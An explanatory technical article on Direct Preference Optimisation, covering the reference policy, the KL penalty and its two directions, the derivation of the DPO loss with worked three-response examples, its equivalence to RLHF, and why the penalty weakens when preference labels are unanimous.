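# What Direct Preference Optimisation and its variants assume about the reference policy and the KL constraint

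## What are the reference policy and the KL penalty, and why are they used?

Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, where a person or another model has marked one response as better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a more direct way to pursue the goal of an older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). That goal is to train the model to produce responses that people rate highly while keeping it close to a fixed model, called the reference policy. Many of the disputes about DPO and its variants concern the requirement to stay close to the reference policy.

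A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, giving every possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the probability of the whole response. Researchers call such a model a policy, a term from reinforcement learning, and write π(y|x) for the probability it gives response y to prompt x. The reference policy, π_ref, is a second model whose weights stay frozen during training. It is usually a copy of the model made just before preference training begins.

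### The pipeline before DPO

This way of training language models goes back to *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), in which Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to continue stories in a given style and to summarise articles. OpenAI later applied the method on a larger scale to GPT-3 to produce the InstructGPT models. Their training, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), follows the usual order of steps.

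The process starts with supervised fine-tuning. Contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The resulting model is then used both as the starting point for further training and as the reference policy.

Labellers then gave their preferences by ranking four to nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs. The reward-model dataset covered 33,000 prompts, and most of the responses came from the supervised models. Labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so any account of their choices must allow for some randomness.

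The Bradley-Terry model does this. It assumes that every response has a numerical reward r(x, y), and that the probability of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% probability of being preferred. A response whose reward is higher by one point is preferred with probability 73%, and one whose reward is higher by three points with probability 95%. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt does not change these probabilities, so comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of the reward.

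Researchers then train a reward model r, usually a language model whose last layer they replace with one that outputs a single number. For each prompt x with a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l, training lowers the loss −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)). The loss falls as the preferred response's score increases relative to the rejected one's.

Reinforcement learning comes last. The language model answers fresh prompts (31,000 of them for InstructGPT, with no human labels), the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO) shifts probability towards answers that score well. The training does not pursue the score alone. It maximises the KL-regularised objective, averaged over prompts:

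expected reward of the model's responses − β KL(π‖π_ref)

The second term is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. The coefficient β sets how much reward the model must gain to justify a given distance. In practice, engineers subtract β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] from the reward of each response. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that because this logarithm is a sum over tokens, the penalty applies to every token, while the reward usually arrives only at the end.

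The pipeline is still in use, but it is now only one part of post-training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) places preference training between supervised fine-tuning and a newer kind of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

### Two directions of KL divergence

For a single prompt the divergence in the penalty is

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y|x) log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]

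with the sum running over all possible responses. The factor π(y|x) in front makes this an average over the trained model's own responses: draw a response from the model, take the logarithm of how much likelier it is under the model than under the reference, and average over many draws. Swapping the two distributions gives KL(π_ref‖π), which averages log(π_ref/π) over the reference's responses instead. Both quantities are zero when the distributions agree and positive otherwise, but they can rank the same changes very differently.

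Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B, and the reference gives A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. One trained model has moved to an even split. Its divergences, in nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms), are

KL(π‖π_ref) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51

KL(π_ref‖π) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37

Another trained model has gone the other way and almost stopped producing B.

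| Trained model | KL(π‖π_ref) | KL(π_ref‖π) |
|---|---|---|
| A 0.5, B 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| A 0.999, B 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.37 |

The two models are equally far from the reference under KL(π_ref‖π). Under KL(π‖π_ref), the even split is five times as far as the other model, because the model that has nearly dropped B rarely samples it, so B contributes little to the average. If that model drops B altogether, KL(π‖π_ref) rises only to ln(1/0.9), about 0.105, while KL(π_ref‖π) becomes infinite. The RLHF penalty, KL(π‖π_ref), therefore penalises a model heavily for adopting responses that are unlikely under the reference, but only lightly for abandoning responses the reference would sometimes give. As the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, a response with zero probability under the reference can never gain any, since the penalty would be infinite.

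KL(π‖π_ref) is also more convenient for reinforcement learning. The divergence has to be estimated from samples, because there are too many possible responses to sum over, and reinforcement learning already generates samples from the trained model. KL(π_ref‖π) needs samples from the reference policy, so it suits training on a fixed set of responses that the reference generated in advance. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses it for this reason. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compares the two on mathematics with a 1.7-billion-parameter model and reports better results with KL(π‖π_ref), probably because KL(π_ref‖π) kept the model's output more random than the task required.

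The KL penalty is an average over the model's own responses, so a correct gradient has to account for changes in both the log-ratio for each response and the set of responses being averaged. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that if software treats the sampled responses as fixed and differentiates log(π/π_ref), the resulting gradient averages to zero, so the penalty exerts no systematic pull towards the reference. In the paper's experiments with two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, this gradient also made several training runs unstable. Subtracting the same log-ratio from the reward gives the right gradient. A formula that contains log(π/π_ref) is therefore not necessarily a KL penalty. This matters for DPO because its loss evaluates such ratios on a fixed set of responses.

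Papers name the two directions of the KL divergence inconsistently, so the order of the arguments is a safer guide than the name. Shah and colleagues follow the common convention of calling KL(π‖π_ref) the "reverse" KL, whereas *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) calls it "forward".

### The reasons for staying close

Engineers most often justify the KL penalty by pointing to the limits of the reward model. It is trained on a limited set of responses, most of them written by the supervised model or a similar model, so its scores are reliable only for text of that kind. Without the penalty, the policy can drift towards responses that score highly but are poor, or even gibberish, as *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) puts it.

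*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), a paper from OpenAI, measured this effect early on by training several summarisers against one reward model with different values of β and asking people to compare the results with human-written summaries. A little optimisation improved the summaries. With more, people's ratings fell below what the reward model predicted, and under the heaviest optimisation its scores were negatively correlated with human preference. This fall in true quality while the learned reward keeps rising is called overoptimisation.

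Another remedy is to collect new comparisons during training, so that the reward model can learn about new kinds of response as the policy starts to produce them. Ziegler and colleagues tried this, retraining their reward model 19 times during a run. It appeared to help with summarisation and made little difference to the simpler style tasks, but it complicated the software and made the quality of the labels hard to control. The KL penalty can be seen as an easier substitute for collecting these extra labels.

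Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that the KL penalty would be necessary even with a perfect reward. Without it, expected reward is highest when the model puts all its probability on the single best response, even if others are almost as good. They argue that the full distribution is useful even for a task such as translation, where a user wants one answer, because it carries information about the model's uncertainty and because some methods get better answers by sampling several and combining them. Rafailov and colleagues also say that the penalty keeps responses varied and prevents collapse onto single high-reward answers, in addition to keeping the model close to the responses on which the reward model is accurate.

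How well the penalty protects variety depends on β. At the optimum of the KL-regularised objective, the odds between two responses equal their odds under the reference multiplied by exp(reward difference/β). *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) works out what this implies. With β at 0.001, a reward difference of only 0.01 multiplies the odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so the optimum itself is close to a single answer. When two responses earn equal rewards, their odds stay the same as under the reference whatever β is, so a correct but unusual solution stays unusual. The penalty therefore protects variety only when β is large relative to the differences in reward, and it protects only variety that the reference already had. The theoretical analysis in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*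 (2025) similarly finds that the penalty preserves some diversity but lowers training accuracy, and that it can hinder learning when the starting model is weak.

In their style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues also relied on the KL penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic, a reason that later accounts tend to leave out. They asked labellers only whether a continuation was cheerful or vividly descriptive. The reference policy therefore supplied part of the task's definition, namely everything about good writing that the labellers were not asked to judge.

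### Penalty or hard limit

Many papers, including those by Ziegler and colleagues and Rafailov and colleagues, use the term "KL constraint", although the objective in both of these papers contains a penalty. A strictly constrained objective would maximise expected reward subject to KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ ε, for some fixed limit ε.

The two-response example shows how the penalty differs from a hard limit. The reference again gives B probability 0.1, B has the higher reward, and β = 0.1. If B's reward is higher by 0.01, the optimal policy under the penalty raises its probability only to 0.11. A lead of 0.22 raises it to about 0.5, at a distance of 0.51 nats from the reference, and a lead of 0.44 raises it to about 0.9, at 1.76 nats. Under a hard limit of ε = 0.51 nats, B would end at about 0.5 in all three cases. With the penalty, the policy moves further from the reference as B's lead grows, with no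 fixed cap, whereas with the hard limit it moves exactly as far as ε allows, whatever the size of the lead.

A KL limit and a KL penalty can still give the same optimum on a given prompt. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) proves, for a related KL term, that every binding limit has a penalty coefficient with the same optimum, and that a limit which does not bind needs no penalty. But the matching coefficient generally depends on the prompt and the reward. In the example, a limit of 0.51 nats corresponds to β = 0.1 when B leads by 0.22 and to β = 0.2 when B leads by 0.44. Using a single β for a whole dataset therefore lets the policy move different distances from the reference on different prompts.

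This difficulty was known before anyone applied the method to language models. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) explain that PPO's predecessor, TRPO, used a hard limit because no single β worked well across problems, or even throughout one training run. They tested a penalty whose β doubles when the measured divergence exceeds 1.5 times a target and halves when it falls below the target divided by 1.5. They measured divergence from the policy before the latest update, so the penalty restrains the size of each update but does not bound the total distance from a fixed reference.

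Ziegler and colleagues applied the idea to the reference policy. They had found that runs with the same β but different random seeds could end at quite different divergences from it, so in some experiments they adjusted β during training to hold the divergence near 6 nats for descriptive text and 10 nats for cheerful text. A penalty adjusted this way behaves much like a limit, but it requires measuring the divergence on the model's own responses during training.

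### What DPO removes

The reinforcement learning stage takes a lot of compute. With PPO, it uses four networks: the policy, the reference, the reward model, and a value function that predicts how much reward a partly written response will receive. It also has to generate new text throughout. For the 6.7-billion-parameter summariser of 2020, this stage alone took roughly 320 GPU-days. Rafailov and colleagues describe the whole procedure as complex and often unstable.

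DPO keeps the KL-regularised objective and the Bradley-Terry model but removes the separate reward model, the reinforcement learning algorithm and the sampling of responses during training. It combines a fixed dataset of preference pairs, the reference policy and β in a classification loss that ordinary supervised training can minimise. In the original DPO paper's experiments, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did as well as PPO or better. DPO still compares the model with the reference policy, but only on responses in the dataset, whereas RLHF compares them on responses the model generates during training.

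## How is the DPO loss derived, and what does each step assume?

The DPO loss comes from a formula for the optimal policy under the KL-regularised objective. Earlier researchers had used this formula to derive a policy from a reward. Rafailov and colleagues inverted it to find the reward for which a given policy would be optimal. Substituting that reward into the loss for training a reward model gives a loss that trains the policy directly. The algebra is short and exact, but each step relies on an assumption, and several of these assumptions are hard to satisfy with a real language model.

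As a running example, suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference policy gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their true rewards are 0, 1 and 2, so the reference most often produces the worst response. Most of the formulas below concern a single prompt and omit x.

### The optimal policy

For one prompt, the KL-regularised objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π_ref(y)]

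Both sums are averages over the policy's own responses, so they combine into one. Taking −β outside, and writing r(y)/β as the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β), gives

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β))]

This is almost a KL divergence. The only obstacle is that the quantities π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) do not add up to 1. Call their sum Z. Dividing each of them by Z produces a proper probability distribution,

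π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

and the objective becomes

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*)

The term β log Z does not depend on π, so the objective is highest when the divergence is zero, which happens at π = π*. Its value there is β log Z.

In the example with β = 1, the three quantities are 0.5, 0.3e and 0.2e², or about 0.500, 0.815 and 1.478. They sum to Z = 2.793, and dividing each by Z gives the optimal probabilities 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529. Repeating the calculation with other values of β shows how the penalty works.

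| Policy | A | B | C | Expected reward | KL(π‖π_ref), nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Optimum, β = 10 | 0.465 | 0.308 | 0.227 | 0.76 | 0.003 |
| Optimum, β = 1 | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 | 1.35 | 0.32 |
| Optimum, β = 0.5 | 0.037 | 0.163 | 0.801 | 1.76 | 0.92 |
| Optimum, β = 0.1 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | above 0.999 | 2.00 | 1.61 |

A response gains probability only if its reward exceeds β log Z. At β = 1 this threshold is 1.03, so B loses a little probability even though its reward is higher than that of the reference policy's most likely response. Moving all the probability to C at this value of β would give a reward of 2 minus a penalty of log 5, or 1.61. The result is 0.39, which is lower than the reference policy's 0.70 before any training.

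This step assumes that the policy can be any distribution. Rafailov and colleagues state the result for a "general non-parametric policy class", in which the probabilities for each prompt can vary freely. A real language model uses the same weights for every prompt, so π* is attainable only if some setting of those weights produces the right distribution on all prompts at once. This condition is called realisability. Z must also be finite, as Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) note in *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*. It always is when the rewards are bounded.

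### The implicit reward

Taking logarithms of the formula for π* and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(y) = β log[π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β log Z

At β = 1, the log-ratios in the example are −1.027 for A, −0.027 for B and 0.973 for C. Adding log Z, which is 1.027, recovers the rewards 0, 1 and 2. At β = 0.5, the log-ratios are −2.613, −0.613 and 1.387, which are twice as far apart. Multiplying them by β gives −1.306, −0.306 and 0.694, and adding β log Z = 1.306 again recovers 0, 1 and 2. The two optimal policies are quite different, but the same reward differences can be recovered from either policy and its β.

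The implicit reward of a response y is β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)], which is defined for any policy π, whether or not π is optimal for a reward we care about. Substituting it into the formula for the optimal policy gives back π, because the terms π_ref(y) × π(y)/π_ref(y) already add up to 1. Every policy is therefore the exact optimum for its own implicit reward. This holds even before training, when the policy equals the reference and its implicit reward is zero everywhere. As Yamashita and colleagues point out, the implicit reward changes with the policy during training, so this correspondence does not mean that training maximises a fixed reward.

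Rafailov and colleagues prove that log-ratios of probabilities can express every reward a reward model could, provided that rewards differing only by a constant for each prompt count as equivalent. Comparisons cannot distinguish equivalent rewards, which also have the same optimal policy because the constant cancels in the division by Z. The theorem states that each class of equivalent rewards contains exactly one member of the form β log(π/π_ref), the one for which Z equals 1. For the rewards (0, 1, 2), this member is (−1.027, −0.027, 0.973) when β = 1 and (−1.306, −0.306, 0.694) when β = 0.5. The level of an implicit reward therefore does not measure absolute quality. B's implicit reward is negative because its probability has fallen below the reference's.

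The theorem requires β > 0 and a reference that gives every response positive probability. If π_ref(y) were zero, the ratio would be undefined. Language models formally satisfy this condition because their output layer gives every token some probability. However, the monograph *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that the probability of a whole response can be extremely small. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes the implicit reward as poorly calibrated in such cases. If training raises a response's probability from 10⁻⁴⁰ to 10⁻³⁰, its log-ratio rises by 23, although neither model would produce that response in practice.

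### The preference probabilities

The formula for the reward still contains Z, a sum over all possible responses. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ responses of 100 tokens, so nobody can compute Z directly, and estimating it is expensive. The Bradley-Terry model removes the problem, because it uses only the difference between two rewards and both contain the same β log Z. Substituting the formula for the reward gives

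P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(β log[π*(y₁)/π_ref(y₁)] − β log[π*(y₂)/π_ref(y₂)])

The unknown sum Z cancels, but only between responses to the same prompt, since Z generally differs between prompts. It also cancels for rankings of more than two responses, for which Rafailov and colleagues derive a similar loss.

For a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l, the policy margin is log π(y_w) − log π(y_l), and the reference margin is the same difference under π_ref. The relative margin is the policy margin minus the reference margin. Rearranging the terms shows that the probability above is the logistic function of β times the relative margin.

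If C is the preferred response and A is the rejected one, the reference margin is log(0.2/0.5) = −0.92. At the optimum for β = 1, the policy margin is log(0.529/0.179) = 1.08, so the margin relative to the reference is 2.00 and the preference probability is σ(2), about 0.88. At the optimum for β = 0.5, the policy margin is 3.08 and the relative margin is 4.00. Multiplying that relative margin by β gives 2 again.

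This step assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with finite rewards. The log-odds of C over B (1) and of B over A (1) must then add up to the log-odds of C over A (2). No reward function can match preferences that don't add up this way. Finite rewards also can't represent a case where everyone always prefers C to A, because the difference in reward would have to be infinite. No policy that gives both responses positive probability could match that difference.

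### The loss

So far the policy has been π*, which nobody knows. The final step is to replace it with the model under training, π_θ, where θ stands for its weights, and to choose the weights that make the observed labels most probable. This is the standard statistical method of maximum likelihood. Taking the negative logarithm of the probability of each label gives the DPO loss for a pair:

−log σ(β log[π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)])

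Training minimises the average of this quantity over the dataset. This is the reward-model loss from the older pipeline, with the implicit reward replacing a separate network's output. Each pair requires four log-probabilities, one for each response under the policy and under the reference. The reference never changes, so engineers can compute its two log-probabilities once and store them.

To see where the loss leads, suppose that a large number of people compare C with A, and that a fraction p of them prefer C. The average loss on this pair is lowest when the model's predicted probability equals p, which means

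relative margin = (1/β) log[p/(1 − p)]

Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) prove the general version in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*. With unlimited data and no restriction on the predictor, the loss is lowest exactly when the predictor equals the log-odds of the preference. For C and A, p is 0.88 and the log-odds are 2, so the relative margin should be 2 at β = 1 and 4 at β = 0.5, as in the optimal policies above. The loss there is 0.37. It stays above zero because 12% of the labels favour A, so a correct model must give that preference a probability of 0.12.

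This step assumes enough data, and good enough optimisation, to reach the minimum of the average loss over the whole population of prompts and labels. Small samples can be misleading. If only ten people compare C with A, there is a 28% chance that all ten prefer C. If they do, the loss on that pair keeps falling as the margin grows, so no finite margin minimises it.

### The gradient and its weight

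Gradient descent on the loss changes the weights in the direction

β × σ(implicit reward of y_l − implicit reward of y_w) × [∇ log π_θ(y_w) − ∇ log π_θ(y_l)]

averaged over the pairs. The bracket is the direction that increases the log-probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. The logistic factor in front is a weight between 0 and 1, equal to the probability that the current model assigns to the opposite label. A pair that the implicit reward orders wrongly gets a weight above 0.5, and one that it already orders correctly by a wide margin gets a weight near zero.

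When the model starts as a copy of the reference, all implicit rewards are zero, so every pair has a weight of 0.5 and a loss of log 2, about 0.69. Only changes from the reference affect the weight, so it starts the same whichever response the reference favours. In the example, the reference is 2.5 times as likely to produce A as C, but a pair labelled C over A starts with the same weight as one labelled A over C.

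The margin stops changing when the updates from opposing labels cancel, even though the weights are still above zero. In the example, 88% of the labels favour C over A, and each has a weight of 0.12 at the optimum. The other 12% favour A, and each has a weight of 0.88, so the two groups have equal and opposite effects on the margin. Rafailov and colleagues found the weight important in practice, because a simpler method without it, which just raised the probability of preferred responses and lowered that of rejected ones, could make the model degenerate.

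### Why β measures the strength of the penalty

In the KL-regularised objective, β multiplies the penalty. The DPO loss has no separate penalty, and β multiplies the relative margin instead. The target margin, (1/β) log[p/(1 − p)], connects the two roles, because a larger β means that a smaller departure from the reference is enough to account for the same preferences. For C over A, the target relative margin is 0.2 at β = 10, 2 at β = 1 and 20 at β = 0.1, the default in the DPO paper's experiments.

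β also multiplies the gradient, so at the start of training a larger β produces a larger gradient on every pair. This can give the impression that increasing β makes the model move further from the reference. It does initially increase the pull, but it also brings the target closer.

β can be read as a penalty strength only if the reward has a fixed scale. Yamashita and colleagues observe that multiplying the reward and β by the same number leaves the optimal policy unchanged. For example, rewards of (0, 10, 20) with β = 10 give the same optimal policy as rewards of (0, 1, 2) with β = 1, so β alone does not determine how far the policy moves from the reference policy.

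The Bradley-Terry model fixes the scale of the reward by relating differences in reward to how consistently people choose one response over another, and this gives β a definite meaning. If 73% of labels favour C over B, the difference in reward must be 1, since a difference of 10 would mean that 99.995% of labels favoured C.

The unit of reward therefore depends on how random the labels are, which can differ between datasets. Suppose the responses stay the same but the labellers are less careful, so that all the log-odds halve and only 73% of labels favour C over A. With β still at 1, the DPO optimum becomes (0.325, 0.322, 0.353). The original labels would give the same policy with β = 2. Noisier labels thus have the same effect as a stronger penalty, and the same β can let the policy move quite different amounts from the reference on two datasets.

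### Which pairs the data must contain

Matching the margins on the compared pairs does not determine the whole policy. Suppose the dataset compares only A with B, so C does not appear in the loss. At β = 1 the loss is lowest when B is 1.63 times as likely as A. The policies (0.376, 0.614, 0.010) and (0.004, 0.006, 0.990) both reach this minimum, though the optimum of the KL-constrained objective gives C a probability of 0.529. A KL penalty computed on the model's own responses would distinguish between these policies, but the DPO loss contains no such term.

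Adding comparisons of B with C solves the problem. The two relative margins and the requirement that probabilities add up to 1 then determine all three probabilities, without a direct comparison of A with C. In general, a chain of comparisons must connect each response to a prompt with every other response to it. No dataset can connect all 10⁴⁷⁰ responses this way, so a language model has to generalise from the responses it has seen to those it has not, and the derivation gives no guarantee about how well it will do so.

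The theorem does not require the pairs to come from a particular source. The reference policy, π_ref, is the baseline for measuring margins, while the data distribution, μ, determines how often each pair appears. If both responses in a pair are independent draws from the example's reference, 30% of the draws compare A with B, 20% compare A with C and 12% compare B with C, while the rest contain the same response twice. Drawing the three responses with equal probability would make the three comparisons equally common but would not change their target margins, so the optimum with unlimited data would stay the same. With limited data, the rarer comparisons would give noisier estimates.

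Rafailov and colleagues nevertheless recommend sampling the pairs from the reference. If the model that produced the pairs is unavailable, they recommend fine-tuning another model on the preferred responses in the dataset and using the result as the reference, to reduce the mismatch between the reference and the model that produced the data. Of their three main experiments, only the one on film reviews used pairs from its own reference, with four sampled continuations for each of 25,000 openings. The summarisation data came from a different but similarly trained model. The 170,000 conversations in the dialogue experiment came from an unknown model, so the researchers made a substitute reference by fine-tuning the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on the preferred responses.

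Using the distribution of preferred responses as a substitute reference changes the DPO optimum, because those responses already reflect the labels. In the example, if the two responses in each pair are drawn independently from the original reference, the preferred responses follow the distribution (0.355, 0.342, 0.304). With this as the reference and β = 1, the optimum moves from (0.179, 0.292, 0.529) to (0.101, 0.263, 0.636). The derivation remains valid, but it gives the optimum for a KL penalty measured from the substitute reference, and the labels affect the result twice, through the reference and through the loss.

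### What "equivalent to RLHF" means

The claim that DPO solves the same problem as RLHF is a claim about the optimum. The policy that minimises the DPO loss is the one that maximises the KL-regularised objective for the true reward, provided that:

1. the reference gives positive probability to every response, and β is positive;
2. the policy class contains π*;
3. preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model with finite rewards;
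4. for each prompt, the compared pairs link all the responses;
5. the data and the optimisation are good enough to reach the population minimum of the loss.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that π* must also give the preferred response the higher probability, although none of the steps above uses this premise.

RLHF needs similar assumptions to reach the same policy. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, prove that with unlimited data and exact optimisation, RLHF and DPO perform equally well if the reward model can represent the true reward and the policy can represent π*. If only one of these two representation conditions holds, either method can perform better.

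DPO can produce the same policy from finite data as fitting a reward model and then optimising the policy against it. Suppose 70 of 100 labels favour B over A and 75 of 100 favour C over B. An unrestricted reward model would learn rewards of about 0, 0.85 and 1.95 for A, B and C, and the optimal policy for those rewards at β = 1 is (0.192, 0.269, 0.538). DPO reaches the same policy from the same labels, so its error relative to the truth is the same. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove a general version in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. The result holds for any dataset size if the reward model and the policy can express the same set of rewards, optimisation is exact, and the model can represent the best policy for the DPO loss. Where several policies are equally good, the two methods have the same set of optima, but training runs may end at different members of that set.

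Outside these conditions, DPO and RLHF can learn different policies from the same data. Shi and colleagues construct a task in which the reward depends on only k out of d features. With n comparisons, DPO's error is at least of order d/n, while a reward model designed to select a few relevant features has an error of order (k log d)/n. If 10 out of 10,000 features matter, the reward model's error is about a hundred times smaller, ignoring constants. Both methods would find the right answer with unlimited data, but RLHF could approximate it well with far fewer labels.

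RLHF and DPO also differ during training. RLHF applies the KL penalty throughout, whereas in DPO, according to Raheja and Pochhi, the KL constraint holds only at the optimal solution and not during optimisation. If a DPO run stops early or goes wrong, there is therefore no guarantee that the policy will be close to the reference. Changing the data can make the two methods more alike. Shi and colleagues show that if the preference pairs come from a particular mixture of distributions built from the current policy and the reference, the gradient of the DPO loss approximates that of the RLHF objective, as long as the implicit reward is already close to the true one.

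DPO and reinforcement learning give different results in practice. In 2023 Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with PPO on film reviews, using a sentiment classifier as the true reward so that they could measure both reward and KL divergence exactly as the objective defines them. DPO achieved a higher reward than PPO at every level of divergence, even when PPO had access to the classifier, so PPO's policies were not optimal for the objective it was trying to maximise. Later comparisons have tended to favour reinforcement learning. In 2025 Swamy and colleagues cited academic, industrial and open-source studies in which training a reward model and then applying reinforcement learning did better than training on a fixed set of pairs. Their own experiments best support the explanation that judging responses is often simpler than producing them, so a good reward model is easier to learn from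 limited data than a good policy.

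## Why does the KL penalty lose its force when preferences look certain?

In DPO, β limits how far the policy moves from the reference only if labels on the same pair sometimes disagree. When all the labels favour one response, the DPO loss keeps falling as the policy moves further from the reference, however large β is. Preference datasets often hold only one label per pair, so the problem is common.

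### How the target margin grows with agreement

Recall that when a fraction p of the labels on a pair favour y_w, the average DPO loss on that pair is lowest at a relative margin of

m = (1/β) log[p/(1 − p)]

The table gives this target for the default β of 0.1 and for a penalty a hundred times stronger. The last column assumes that the prompt has only two possible responses, both equally likely under the reference policy.

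| p | Target margin, β = 0.1 (nats) | Target margin, β = 10 (nats) | Rejected response's probability, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 13.9 | 0.14 | 0.47 |
| 0.99 | 46.0 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| 0.999 | 69.1 | 0.69 | 0.33 |
| 1 | infinite | infinite | 0 |

At β = 0.1, the penalty is already weak when p is 0.8, since a margin of 13.9 nats multiplies the odds between the two responses by about a million. At β = 10, if the two responses start out equally likely, the rejected one keeps a third of their combined probability even when 999 people in 1,000 prefer the other. If all 1,000 prefer the other, the rejected response's probability falls to zero.

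Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, trace the problem to the log-odds. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 adds as much to the target margin as raising it from 0.5 to 0.91, although people's opinions barely change. At p = 1 the Bradley-Terry model requires an infinite difference in reward. The KL penalty cannot offset that at any finite β, because KL(π‖π_ref) stays bounded when the policy abandons a response. In the two-response case, the penalty for dropping the rejected response altogether is β log 2, or 6.9 at β = 10.

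### Why finite data looks certain

Few real preferences are unanimous, but small samples of labels often are. If 80% of people would prefer y_w, a single label still gives an observed frequency of 1 or 0. Three labels all agree 52% of the time, five 33% and ten 11%. With one label per pair, the optimum gives one response in every pair zero probability. When 80% of people would prefer y_w, that response is y_w a fifth of the time.

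Proofs that DPO and RLHF are equivalent usually exclude this case by assumption. Azar and colleagues prove a version that does not need the Bradley-Terry model to be true, but they assume that the reward-model loss has a minimiser, specifically to rule out infinite rewards. *LatentCP-DPO* (2026) also assumes that the data have an attainable minimum when it defines its DPO estimator.

The same problem is well known in logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no label from a weighted sum of features. If some choice of weights classifies every example correctly, the data are linearly separable. Doubling those weights makes every prediction more confident and lowers the loss, so no finite weights minimise it. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that under gradient descent the weights grow without limit, while their direction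 converges very slowly to the one that separates the classes by the widest margin.

Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, apply this result to DPO. For small changes in a model's weights, each pair's relative margin is approximately a linear function of the change, so DPO becomes logistic regression with one example per pair. The data are separable if some change in the weights raises every margin at once. Such a change exists whenever the pairs' gradients are linearly independent, which is plausible for a model with billions of weights and a dataset with thousands of pairs.

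### Saturation

Training does not necessarily reach an infinite target. On a pair with a unanimous label, the gradient with respect to the margin m has size βσ(−βm). At β = 0.1, this is 0.05 at the start of training, 0.001 at a margin of 46.0 and 0.0001 at 69.1. The gradient shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it, an effect known as saturation.

The resulting slowdown is easy to calculate in the simplest case, where plain gradient descent acts on the margin of a single pair. After a training time t, measured as the number of steps times the learning rate, the margin satisfies

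βm + exp(βm) − 1 = β²t

At β = 0.1, a margin of 46.0 takes 23 times as long to reach as a margin of 13.9, and a margin of 69.1 takes nearly ten times as long as 46.0. The margin has no upper limit, but it soon grows only logarithmically with training time.

Sasaki and Sato found slow growth of this kind when they trained GPT-2 Medium, a small language model with 355 million parameters, on 100 pairs from Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless responses. The gap in log-probability between preferred and rejected responses was 11.7 after one pass through the data and 128.6 after 1,000 passes. In a larger test with 1,000 pairs, they added up the gradient weight each pair received during training. The top tenth of pairs held about 11% of the total early on and 40–44% after 1,000 passes. Late in training, the pairs that are hardest to fit therefore have the most influence, and these may well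 include the mislabelled ones.

### Experiments with three responses

Azar and colleagues tested DPO on a policy with three possible responses, A, B and C, and one adjustable score for each, which a softmax turned into probabilities. The dataset had one label for each pair, with A preferred to B, B to C, and A to C. They trained for 18,000 steps with the Adam optimiser at a learning rate of 0.01, and repeated each run with 10 random seeds. For every value of β they tried, DPO put essentially all the probability on A.

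The data allow this because all three margins can grow together. The Adam optimiser also contributes, because it divides each step by a running estimate of the gradient's size. Its steps therefore shrink much less than the gradient does, and 18,000 of them are enough to drive three scores far apart.

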